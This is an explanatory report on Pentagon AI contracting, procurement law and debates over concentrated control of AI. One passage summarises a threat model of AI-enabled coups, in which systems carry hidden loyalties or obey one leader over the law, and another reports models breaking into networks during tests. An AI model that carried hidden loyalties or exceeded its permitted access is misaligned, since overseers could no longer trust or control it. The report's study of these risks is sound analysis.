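# Defence contracts for AI chip and software firms, and whether national-security reasoning centralises control of AI

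## How AI firms came to sell to the military and what critics fear

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since a September 2025 order) buys artificial intelligence from companies that sell much the same technology to the public. Its suppliers include the makers of the best-known chatbots, the largest cloud companies and the firm that designs most of the chips that AI runs on. The government also influences what these companies sell, who they sell it to, and who owns and runs them, and it increasingly cites national security when it does so.

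Critics fear that defence contracts centralise control of AI by letting a few companies or officials decide who may build, buy or use advanced systems, and on what terms. Defenders reply that the state needs the best technology on terms it controls, and that military buying can bring in new suppliers.

### What the military buys, and from whom

The trade has four layers, with chips at the bottom. Nvidia designs most of the processors that train and run large AI models, AMD is its main American competitor, and Intel both designs chips and makes them in its own US factories. The next layer is the cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which own data centres and rent out computing time. People in the industry use "compute" to mean the chips, data centres and electricity that a model needs.

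OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI sell frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. They normally keep a model's trained parameters private and sell access to it, so they can attach conditions to its use. Meta instead released Llama as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the parameters and run them. Meta cannot then switch the model off or see what people do with it.

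Data platforms are the top layer. They connect general-purpose models to drone feeds, maintenance records and maps, without which the models are of little use to a commander. Palantir is the leading supplier, and its Maven Smart System is the current form of the programme that Google's staff protested against in 2018. Scale AI and Anduril, which also builds drones, compete for similar work.

One product can pass through most of these layers. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named fourteen partner companies when Meta opened Llama to national-security agencies. Amazon and Microsoft hosted the model on secure clouds, Scale AI adapted it for planning operations, and the weapons maker Lockheed Martin used it to write code and analyse data. Some companies also operate in more than one layer. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and makes the Gemini models; Microsoft runs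 a cloud and resells software from OpenAI, in which it is a major investor. Counting suppliers in a single layer can therefore make the market look more open than it is, because a buyer may have four model makers to choose from and still depend on one chip designer and a few clouds.

### From Project Maven to new rules

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into military work, starting with the analysis of drone footage. Google signed an 18-month contract that September. Fortune (2018) reported that the deal was part of a push by Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, into a government market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated.

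Journalists revealed the contract in March 2018. In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Greene told cloud staff that the contract would end in March 2019, with no follow-on.

That month Google published a set of AI principles. It promised not to build weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance tools that violate "internationally accepted norms". It also promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not committed to forgo other military AI contracts at the time of Greene's announcement. The protesters' gains were real but fairly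 narrow. They ended one contract and got a list of exclusions, and the Pentagon continued Maven without Google.

The leading AI companies loosened their restrictions on military use within about thirteen months of each other, starting with OpenAI. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) that the new policy still banned using OpenAI's service to develop or use weapons but dropped the wider ban on military use. A spokesman said the company wanted to pursue some national-security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the old policy had plainly ruled out military use, while the new one stressed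 flexibility and compliance with the law. Much warfare is lawful, so requiring legal compliance rules out less than the old ban did.

Meta followed in November 2024, when it exempted US agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use of its models, according to Deccan Herald. Clegg argued that other countries, including China, were racing to build their own open models, and that it was in the interest of democracies for American open models to become the world's standard.

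On 4 February 2025 Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. Google explained in *Responsible AI* that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead in it amid global competition. It replaced its list of things it would not build with a promise to weigh benefits against risks case by case and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Five months later the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

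When Google agreed in spring 2026 to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", its staff protested again. Close to 600 people at first, and eventually around a thousand, signed an open letter, but this time management did not back down. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) interviewed a former employee who had resigned over Maven. She blamed layoffs, which had weakened the staff's bargaining position, and the closure of internal mailing lists and an internal social network, which had made organising harder.

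The position of Google's rivals probably mattered at least as much. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms by then. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had ordered its contractors to stop using the company's products. It had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national-security systems. In 2018 Google could refuse and lose only a contract, but by 2026 a company that refused seemed likely to lose considerably more.

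### How the Pentagon buys AI

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook on competition, pricing and accounting. But the Pentagon buys much of its AI through prototype agreements, which officials call "other transaction agreements". Congress first let DARPA use them in 1989 and later extended that authority to the whole department. Officials and the company negotiate price, payment and intellectual property terms from scratch. The agreements are meant to attract firms that would otherwise stay away because of the paperwork.

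Pentagon commitments under these agreements grew about tenfold, from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made the agreements the default for the Pentagon's fast-track software programmes.

One common way to qualify is to give a significant role to a "nontraditional" defence contractor. Congress widened this route partly for newcomers, but the label also covers some of the largest companies in the world. GAO counts Microsoft as nontraditional, with $1.7 billion in such commitments from 2021 to 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) notes that some critics also accuse officials of using the route to give work to established defence contractors with less oversight.

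The stage after the prototype matters most for competition. The Pentagon can award a production contract without a new contest if it used competitive procedures to choose the prototype supplier, the supplier completed the project successfully, and the original agreement provided for a follow-on. According to Defense Acquisition University's *Prototype Other Transactions*, a guide for Pentagon buyers, an official can certify success because the supplier met the main technical goals or because the work produced an unexpectedly good result, and can do so for one useful part before the rest is finished. A rival has fewer places to challenge the award than under an ordinary contract, because GAO, which usually hears such protests, generally lacks jurisdiction.

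The decisive contest can therefore come early, when the sums are small and nobody knows how important the product will be. The Pentagon cannot say how often this happens, because it does not reliably track standard production contracts that grew out of prototypes. GAO looked at 18 weapons programmes that used prototype agreements and found that only two planned to use the no-contest route, while ten planned to move to standard contracts instead. The sample was not representative and included no purchases of chatbots or frontier models. Officials on one of the two programmes said the route suited them because their project was small and mostly software, a description that also fits many AI projects.

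The figure in a press release is usually a contract ceiling, the most that the government may spend. The obligation, the money that it has legally committed, is more informative. The award notice for OpenAI's June 2025 agreement, reproduced by the contract-data site HigherGov, lists a value of $200,000,000 and an obligation at signing of $1,999,998, or about one per cent. Obligations can grow later but may never come near the ceiling. The Army once planned to spend up to $21.9 billion on a Microsoft augmented-reality headset, but it cut the programme back after technical problems and had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025.

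A small contract can still be valuable for the position it gives a supplier, especially on classified networks, where a firm already working there has a head start on one that still has to apply. The Pentagon grades its computing environments by Impact Level. Level 6 is for secret data, and officials use Level 7 for more sensitive material. A company needs security authorisation before its product can run at these levels, and must satisfy officials about the software, the facilities and the people with access to them. A model maker without a classified data centre can use a cloud company that has one, as Meta did with Llama on Amazon's and Microsoft's secure services.

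The agreements also set terms of use. When OpenAI announced its 2025 agreement, it said that every use had to be consistent with its own usage policies. Under an "any lawful use" clause, by contrast, the Pentagon may use the model for anything the law permits, and the company cannot add limits of its own.

### The Defense Production Act

The US government can also compel companies to supply it under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I lets the president require a business to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise get what it needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.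 Because Title I covers services as well as goods, it could in principle apply to cloud computing or access to a model, though it is much less clear that an order could make a company rebuild its product. Title III offers loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand production. Most of the Act's powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026. A Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft of that autumn's stopgap spending law included an extension, and in October the administration was still using the Act, in one case to put $42 million into a gas pipeline, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The pipeline shows how broadly "national defence" can be interpreted. A House bill would confine Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. A committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the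 Senate had no matching bill.

### Two different fears

People who worry about centralised control tend to run two worries together.

One fear is that defence contracts will entrench a handful of AI firms. A firm wins a prototype agreement, gets a follow-on award without competition, and gains authorisation for classified networks. Analysts learn its software and other contractors build on top of it. After a few years the Pentagon faces vendor lock-in, meaning that replacing the supplier would take too much money or time, or sacrifice too much capability. If the same thing happens in each layer, from chips to software, those few firms will have a lasting advantage that rivals find hard to undo.

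The other worry is about the executive branch, meaning the president and the officials who answer to him. It is a large customer that, unlike ordinary customers, can also require firms to fill its orders first, restrict exports, or label a company a security risk. A firm that wants to stay on good terms may make concessions that no statute requires. A Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously feared that "all lawful purposes" contracts would set a precedent, and that tightening the terms would be much harder once the models were more capable. This also entrenches the government's position, making it difficult for voters and legislators, as well as competitors, to undo.

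Evidence that supports the fear of monopoly can weaken the fear of White House control, and vice versa. If the Pentagon throws out a leading supplier and replaces it within months, it shows that it has considerable power over companies and that it was not locked in to that supplier. If officials want a supplier gone but cannot manage without it, they are locked in and their power over the company is limited. Having more suppliers would ease the fear of monopoly but do little about White House control, and could even strengthen that control, because a company that knows it is replaceable has less room to refuse.

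Both fears can be right at once. A company might hold a position that no rival can challenge, but keep it only as long as it pleases the officials who granted it. Each fear needs separate evidence. The companies' power depends on whether competitors can enter the market and whether the Pentagon can switch suppliers. Assessing the executive's power requires knowing whether officials changed what a firm did, what legal power they used, and whether a court or Congress could have stopped them.

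## The arguments that security reasoning concentrates control, and the replies

Critics on the left mostly fear the companies, while libertarians mostly fear the state. Members of a third group, which includes AI-safety researchers and a former chief executive of Google, disagree with each other about whether the US should deliberately centralise AI development. They all start from the rivalry with China but draw very different conclusions.

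### Rivalry with China as a defence against antitrust

In April 2018 a news photographer photographed Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, he planned to call US tech companies a "key asset for America" and to warn that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021, when the House of Representatives was considering antitrust bills aimed at the largest platforms, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that the bills endangered national security. The group warned that one bill, which would have made platforms work with rival services, could force American companies to share data with foreign ones. Twelve former senior defence officials then signed a letter making similar points. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations with funding from, or connections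 to, big tech companies.

AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) connects these episodes. AI Now, a research group that wants much tighter control of the industry, argues roughly as follows. The largest firms tell Congress that weakening them would help China. Legislators who believe this start to treat the firms as strategic assets and hold back on rules about competition, privacy and accountability, which would have limited the firms' market power. On this view, security reasoning protects that power whether or not it makes anyone safer.

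According to AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2025 Landscape Report* (2025), AI firms first used the race with China to fend off regulation and now also use it to win subsidies and investment, a shift that began under President Biden. OpenAI, for example, argued that the freedom to train models on copyrighted work was a matter of national security. Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) identifies military and surveillance purchasing and weak antitrust enforcement as further forms of support. Chen (2026), in *The Big AI State*, also sees industrial policy where many people see only deregulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts that AI raises real security problems but argues that they call for stronger rules.

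Critics disagree about how much the contract income matters to the companies. *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (González, 2024), a paper for Brown University's Costs of War project, cites an estimate that military and intelligence agencies awarded Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company about $28 billion from 2018 to 2022, and calls this an extraordinarily lucrative source of income. The economist Cecilia Rikap, in Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), calls the money loose change. In fiscal year 2025 Microsoft's active Pentagon contracts were worth just over $1.5 billion in total and Google's $18 million, while each company's yearly revenue was hundreds of billions. Rikap thinks the cloud companies want influence, since the more the military depends on them, the more they can ask for in return, such as lighter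 regulation at home and American pressure on foreign governments that try to tax them.

Rikap is probably right about the cloud companies. Her figures come from a public database that leaves out classified work, but even the estimate González uses is less than $6 billion a year for three companies combined. His account fits Palantir better, because more than half of its revenue has come from the federal government since it went public.

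The critics' argument is weakest in linking lobbying to results. AI Now documents well that companies appealed to the Chinese threat, but it is much harder to show that the appeal changed what officials did. Congress did not pass the 2021 bills, but bills fail for many reasons. President Biden rejected the companies' reasoning outright in his competition order that July, arguing that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, both at home and abroad. In 2024 a federal court found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. Rikap counts the mild remedies that followed, and Meta's victory in a separate antitrust case, among the benefits of the industry's alliance with President Trump. But judges made both decisions, and she gives no evidence that security arguments swayed them.

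Security reasoning can also hurt large firms. AI Now concedes that export controls on chips closed off a huge market and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. But Rikap reports that the largest companies have toned down their warnings about China now that they want to sell there and have the White House's open support. This casts doubt on whether the warnings were sincere.

Older cases give clearer evidence of cause and effect. Foster and Arnold (2020) describe several in *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). During the Second World War the Justice Department dropped or postponed cases against Standard Oil, DuPont, General Electric and others. During the Suez crisis, with Europe's oil supply at risk, the Eisenhower administration stopped investigating Western oil companies after the National Security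 Council ruled that antitrust enforcement was "secondary to the national security interest". Two weeks after the attacks of September 11th 2001, a judge ordered Microsoft and the government to reach a settlement, citing the attacks as a reason for speed. But the government broke up AT&T even though Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, argued that its network was essential to military communications and asked the attorney general to drop the case.

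Defenders of the large firms reply that their size makes them useful. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes this argument in the title of one piece, "America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China". ITIF's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025) credits the companies with technologies that must be developed on a large scale, and with infrastructure from data centres to undersea cables.

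Foster and Arnold examined how a break-up would affect the Pentagon's access to AI by asking whether smaller companies would innovate as much, would sell to the military, and could keep their inventions from adversaries. Large firms have more data, computing power and research money to innovate with, but the returns diminish. Researchers at Google found that an image-recognition model improved only logarithmically as they added data, so each further gain required a much larger addition. Large firms also struggle to use the data they have. A third of executives at large US companies said that data trapped in separate departments hindered them. Foster and Arnold also calculated that if a break-up left a company with a quarter of Alphabet's research budget, it would still be larger than 77 of the 100 firms that devote the highest share of their spending to research.

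Incentives favour smaller companies. In 2016 Pentagon contracts brought in less than one per cent of revenue at Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Apple, so these companies had little reason to adapt their products to military needs. A smaller firm with the Pentagon as its main customer would have to adapt. Foster and Arnold reached no verdict, and some of their paper is out of date because it predates ChatGPT. They assumed that the large companies would have little interest in military work, but those companies now seek it even though it still earns them very little. This fits Rikap's explanation rather well.

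Other security specialists are divided over whether to break up the big technology companies. In a debate that the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote up, one team warned that a break-up might stifle innovation and that nothing in current law would stop the pieces from merging again. The other team said the companies had become too big for anyone to hold accountable. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University called the security case against break-ups "backwards", because many of the big companies are integrated with China, which gives Beijing leverage over the US.

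Government records like those from the Suez crisis would do much to settle whether the lobbying works. If they showed that officials dropped an AI or cloud case for security reasons, they would supply the missing step in the critics' argument. It is harder to establish whether having large suppliers helps the Pentagon. The best test would be its experience after a large supplier had shrunk, but scholars still disagree about whether even the AT&T break-up made telecoms more competitive.

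### Secrecy and the cost of clearance

Companies that already do classified work may also face less scrutiny and fewer competitors than they would in an ordinary market. Public procurement databases omit many of the largest known tech contracts because those contracts are classified. González adds that big firms receive subcontracts through obscure "passthrough" companies, so the public record may not name the real supplier. Journalists, most legislators and rival bidders therefore cannot tell what an agency paid or whether the product worked. A newcomer must also pay for security authorisation before it earns anything, and that cost weighs more on a small firm than on a large one.

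Chen, Park and Pasternack (2025) argue in *Booming Military Spending on AI is a Windfall for Tech* that a company can more easily shield itself from oversight as its business becomes more entwined with national security. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticised OpenAI's change of policy in 2024 and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *The A.I. Cold War* that the arms race with China is helping companies avoid safety checks on military systems.

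González also counts at least fifty former defence officials who now work in venture capital or private equity. Secrecy presumably makes them more valuable, because investors will pay well for knowledge of Pentagon purchases that outsiders cannot see.

Some of this secrecy is necessary. An adversary who knows which model analysts use, and on what data, can try to steal it or feed it false information. A military AI tool also gives no lasting advantage if rivals can copy it, which is why Foster and Arnold made containment one of their three tests. But this reasoning mainly justifies hiding how a system works and what it is used for. It is a weaker reason to hide the supplier's name, the price or the contract's limits on use, although these can occasionally reveal a capability.

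Defenders can also point to new firms. Venture capital firms reportedly put nearly $100 billion into defence technology start-ups from 2021 through 2023, 40 per cent more than in the previous seven years combined. González presents the figure as a sign that the military-industrial complex is spreading to Silicon Valley. It is also evidence against the claim that clearance costs keep new firms out, because investors would be unlikely to spend so much on firms that could never win a contract. Anduril was founded in 2017 and the drone-software company Shield AI in 2015. The Pentagon can pay for early prototypes, which helps such firms survive until they have a product to sell.

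But many of the newcomers still depend on the largest companies. The AI Now Institute notes that Palantir runs on Amazon's cloud. The institute also argues that many smaller AI companies are locked in to their cloud provider, which can steer them towards its own models, and that for most of them the surest way to make money is to sell themselves to a bigger company.

The number of start-ups is therefore a poor guide. More useful measures would be how many first-time suppliers gain classified authorisation each year, how long they wait for it, and how many go on to win large production contracts. The reply would be strong if newcomers regularly won such contracts using infrastructure of their own choosing. The critics would be closer to the truth if most newcomers stopped at a prototype, however much investors had put in.

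### Security powers and the private labs

Adam Thierer makes a libertarian argument in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI companies, from "soft" forms such as share stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He objects to both because nobody knows in advance which designs and uses of AI will work, and competing companies find out by trying them. A government with a stake in some of those companies, he argues, has to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. Political choices then replace market competition, and innovation suffers. He thinks free speech is also at risk because AI is an information technology.

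Thierer criticises Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the government to own half of each large AI company, and the Trump administration officials who reportedly discussed taking shares in some of them. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

Ownership is probably not the easiest route to control. Officials can also use export licences, purchasing decisions or the threat of an investigation. AI Now says that the Trump administration has treated antitrust mostly as a political tool against companies it regards as adversaries. Such pressure also extends abroad. Rikap gives the example of Microsoft, which suspended the email account of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor after a US executive order against the court. She borrows the idea of "weaponized interdependence" from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. It means that when one country's companies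 dominate a global network, its government can cut foreigners off from it or watch what passes through it.

The fear of monopoly and the fear of executive power reinforce each other here, because a president can more easily control a market with few suppliers. A president would need a law and a large bureaucracy to control hundreds of suppliers, but might need only a few telephone calls to control three cloud providers and one leading chip designer.

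*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes the most extreme outcome, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group would need far less help. The paper describes three ways this might happen. Leaders could deploy AI systems that obey them personally rather than the law. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others use. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI abilities, such as strategic planning or hacking, to themselves. Military secrecy could make all three easier by reducing the number of people who know what a system can do and whom it obeys.

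Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the argument rests on the history of ordinary coups and on predictions about AI. It also doesn't particularly support Thierer's position, because the paper counts company executives as well as heads of state among the possible culprits, and keeping the government out of the labs would address only part of the danger. Davidson and his colleagues instead want to require AI systems to follow the law, audit them for hidden loyalties, and give several independent parties access to the strongest capabilities.

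One reply is that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide military matters, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal cite Elon Musk, who controls the Starlink satellite network and declined to make it available for a Ukrainian attack, although Ukraine's army relied on it. They ask whether any one person should be able to undermine American policy in a major war simply because he wants to. They also warn that a contractor might withhold a critical product because its leaders disagree politically with the government.

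This is a good argument against giving a supplier a veto over a lawful operation that is already under way. It is less convincing as a defence of whatever the executive branch wants. Voters elect Congress too, and a decision based on statute and open to court review has a democratic authority that private pressure from the White House lacks. Existing law may also barely cover a new capability, which legislators may never have considered, and an "any lawful use" clause then leaves the decision to officials. Refusing to sell also differs from controlling a war, because the government remains free to buy from another supplier if one exists.

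To judge which side is right about a given use of security powers, one could compare companies whose products carry similar risks but whose relations with the White House differ. The security explanation is believable if officials treat these companies alike, and much less so if they act against only the company that is out of favour.

### One national project, or several labs

Some people who worry about AI want more centralisation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how their ideas reached the government. After ChatGPT's release, members of the Biden administration grew concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Many in Washington came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to the first country to build it. Some of the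 officials had a background in catastrophic risk research, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. This complicates AI Now's account, since at least some people in government believed in the race for reasons that had little to do with the industry's profits.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued from these beliefs that the US government would and should take charge of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He expected some form of national project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so China would try to steal it, and a start-up could not protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service. He also thought a private chief executive should not command what would amount to the most powerful weapon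 ever built, when the government has a chain of command and long-standing checks for such things. Finally, he argued that a single project with a clear lead over China could slow down and deal with safety problems, while competing labs would be afraid to.

He thought the arrangement might look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or like a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the state, perhaps set up through defence contracts. He did not expect the government to seize the labs. On this view, defence contracts could be a way to centralise AI, which would count in their favour.

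Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rejected the idea of a huge national AI project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon. They argued that such a project would give China a strong reason to act first, because China would expect its rival either to gain permanent dominance or to lose control of a dangerous system. China could start with espionage, move on to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The project would also be almost impossible to hide. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, because no country can safely bid for dominance without inviting sabotage. The paper recommends deterrence, strict control over advanced chips and model parameters, and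 investment in American chip manufacturing.

The analogy is imperfect because satellites can count missile silos but cannot detect a better training method running in an existing data centre, so a rival might not know when to act. The threat also depends more on what is being built than on who owns it. If China would attack a government project close to superintelligence, it would have nearly as much reason to attack a private lab at the same stage. The argument therefore seems stronger against racing for dominance than against centralisation. It also does little to address power within the US, since strict chip controls would themselves give officials considerable say over who can build AI.

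Rose Hadshar dealt with domestic power more directly in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), also for Forethought. Merging the American labs would end the race among them but might make China race harder. A single project could have the best protection the state can offer, but it would also be the most attractive target in the world. Hadshar found it hard to say whether centralising would reduce racing or improve security overall. The effect on power is clearer. Several labs limit what each can do, and officials or users who distrust one can turn to another, a check that the leaders of a single project and the politicians above them would not face. Hadshar tentatively opposed centralising but stressed the uncertainty.

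Aschenbrenner and Hadshar disagree mainly about whether theft and racing are more dangerous than unchecked control. But the government could improve security without merging the labs, by requiring each one to meet a strict standard and testing whether it does. If foreign spies still stole models from labs that met the standard, Aschenbrenner's case would become much stronger. There would be little reason for a single project if the labs kept their models safe and could agree to slow down when necessary.

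### Publicly owned AI

In 2024, Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Pascal, who had worked at the White House for seven years, proposed another answer to the power of the largest firms. The government would build and run its own data centres, organise public data, train its own models and hire the people to do it. It would also regulate private AI companies as it has traditionally regulated railways and utilities.

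Utility regulation would include "structural separation", which stops the owner of essential infrastructure from competing with the businesses that depend on it. American law once barred railways from owning companies whose goods they carried, such as coal producers, because a railway could charge rival producers more or refuse to carry their coal. A similar rule might stop a cloud company from developing its own models. Non-discrimination rules would require chip makers, cloud companies and model developers to serve all customers on equal terms, and other rules would limit foreign ownership.

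Sitaraman and Pascal present all this as security policy. A government that relies on one supplier, or a handful, has to accept their prices and is exposed to their failures, such as the hack of Microsoft's government customers. If it had its own capacity, it could do the work itself when companies asked for too much, and it would employ people who could judge contractors' products. The argument has some support inside the security establishment. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and Schmidt chaired, described the industry's consolidation as a threat to American competitiveness.

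Washington's existing efforts show how difficult it is to develop AI independently of private firms. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives academics computing power, depends on contributions from the dominant AI firms. A private contractor developed the Pentagon's shared platform for building AI models, which runs on a private cloud. The Department of Energy planned a programme built around its own supercomputers, for which the president's budget requested $455 million. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend about $300 billion on data centres and related infrastructure in 2025 alone. With a budget anywhere near $455 million, a public lab could build specialised tools for government but could not compete with the leading companies. It would also have to buy its chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else.

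The two halves of the proposal would affect control differently. The utility rules would probably disperse it, since they would apply to the most powerful companies and stop them from using a strong position in one layer to take over the next. But a rule that obliges model developers to serve all customers equally could also make it harder for a company to turn the Pentagon away. That would depend largely on whether the law allowed a developer to refuse certain uses as long as it refused them to everyone.

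Public ownership would move some of the companies' power to the state, and in practice to the executive branch, which runs federal agencies. Sitaraman and Pascal expect public AI to receive more oversight from Congress, the courts and the press than private AI does. That is plausible for a civilian research service with published accounts, but much less so for a classified system, where outsiders see little whoever owns the servers. A president who wanted to misuse a public model would also not need a company's cooperation. To disperse control, a public lab would need safeguards that public ownership alone does not provide, such as leadership that the president cannot dismiss at will, a budget and rules of use set by Congress, and users outside the government who would notice if something changed.

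## The 2025 prototype contracts and the 2026 classified-network agreements

The Pentagon's agreements with the makers of frontier models date from the summer of 2025. On 14 July its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic" tools, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps without a person directing each one. Headquarters staff could already use commercial models through an Army service, and Maven already included some. Under the new agreements, the companies would also work with the Pentagon on specifically military uses.

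Officials would not explain how they had checked the models beforehand when DefenseScoop, a news site that covers military technology, asked them in August 2025. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought they should have been more open. He said that when he ran the center, he withheld sensitive details but felt obliged to tell people about the testing.

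### What the four companies agreed to build

In September 2026, the public learned much more from over 400 pages of contract papers, which The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, a law that lets people request government records. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, put the papers online. They cover the four original agreements and later amendments, but many passages are blacked out.

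The companies promised prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", as Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Possible uses include logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". Such broad wording makes sense when nobody yet knows the technology's best uses. It could also help the four companies win follow-on work without a new competition, because a project with such loose aims can succeed in many ways.

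All four agreements also provide for a two-way exchange of information. The companies were to run exercises to imagine possible threats, and to forecast the risks of their own future models. According to the contracts, this would help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that a company has a conflict of interest when it judges the dangers of its own products, and she wanted independent assessments instead. She noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests.

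The Pentagon has good reason to ask labs for forecasts, since nobody outside a lab knows as much about its next model. Khlaaf's objection is strongest if officials rely on the forecasts without having anyone else check them. CDAO also said at the outset that the awards would help the companies understand national-security needs, and knowing what a customer will want next year gives a company a commercial advantage over competitors without that knowledge.

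A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement lets the company place engineers with the military to help staff set up and use its models. The engineers can work at combatant commands, which run operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the papers seemed to be the first to spell out how closely the labs and the Pentagon work together. She described engineers working "in lockstep" with the military on surveillance, targeting and killing.

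That goes somewhat further than the clause, which allows engineers to work in "warfighting support settings" but does not show what any of them has done there. Defence contractors have long sent staff to help units use their equipment. But the arrangement makes vendor lock-in more likely, because once a company's engineers have adapted its model to a command's data and routines, a competitor has to replace their knowledge as well as the software.

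### OpenAI's classified agreement

Until early 2026 Anthropic's Claude, supplied through Palantir, was the only frontier model in use on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted the other companies' models there too, on terms that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. xAI reached a deal for classified systems in February, and OpenAI completed its own on 27 February. OpenAI's deal seems to have been an amendment to its 2025 prototype agreement. If so, the company gained a place on classified networks without competing again, as critics of these agreements would expect.

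OpenAI announced that the military would not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. Lawyers quickly saw a possible gap. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that US agencies may lawfully buy personal information from data brokers. A model that combined enough of this data could produce something very like mass surveillance without breaking any law.

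OpenAI and the Pentagon then added wording, published in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Under the addition, the Pentagon understands this ban to cover deliberate tracking with commercially bought personal data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies would not use the company's services. He admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

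The addition addresses much of Jain's point, but its effect depends heavily on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Intelligence agencies often collect Americans' data while looking for something else, which they call incidental collection. An official could argue that analysing such data is not deliberate surveillance. Tech Policy Press asked why the administration accepted restrictions from OpenAI that it had denounced when Anthropic requested them. One possible reason is that OpenAI's clause begins by tying the limit to existing law, which may leave the Pentagon's lawyers more room to interpret it. Politics may also explain the difference, and the published wording does not show which explanation is right.

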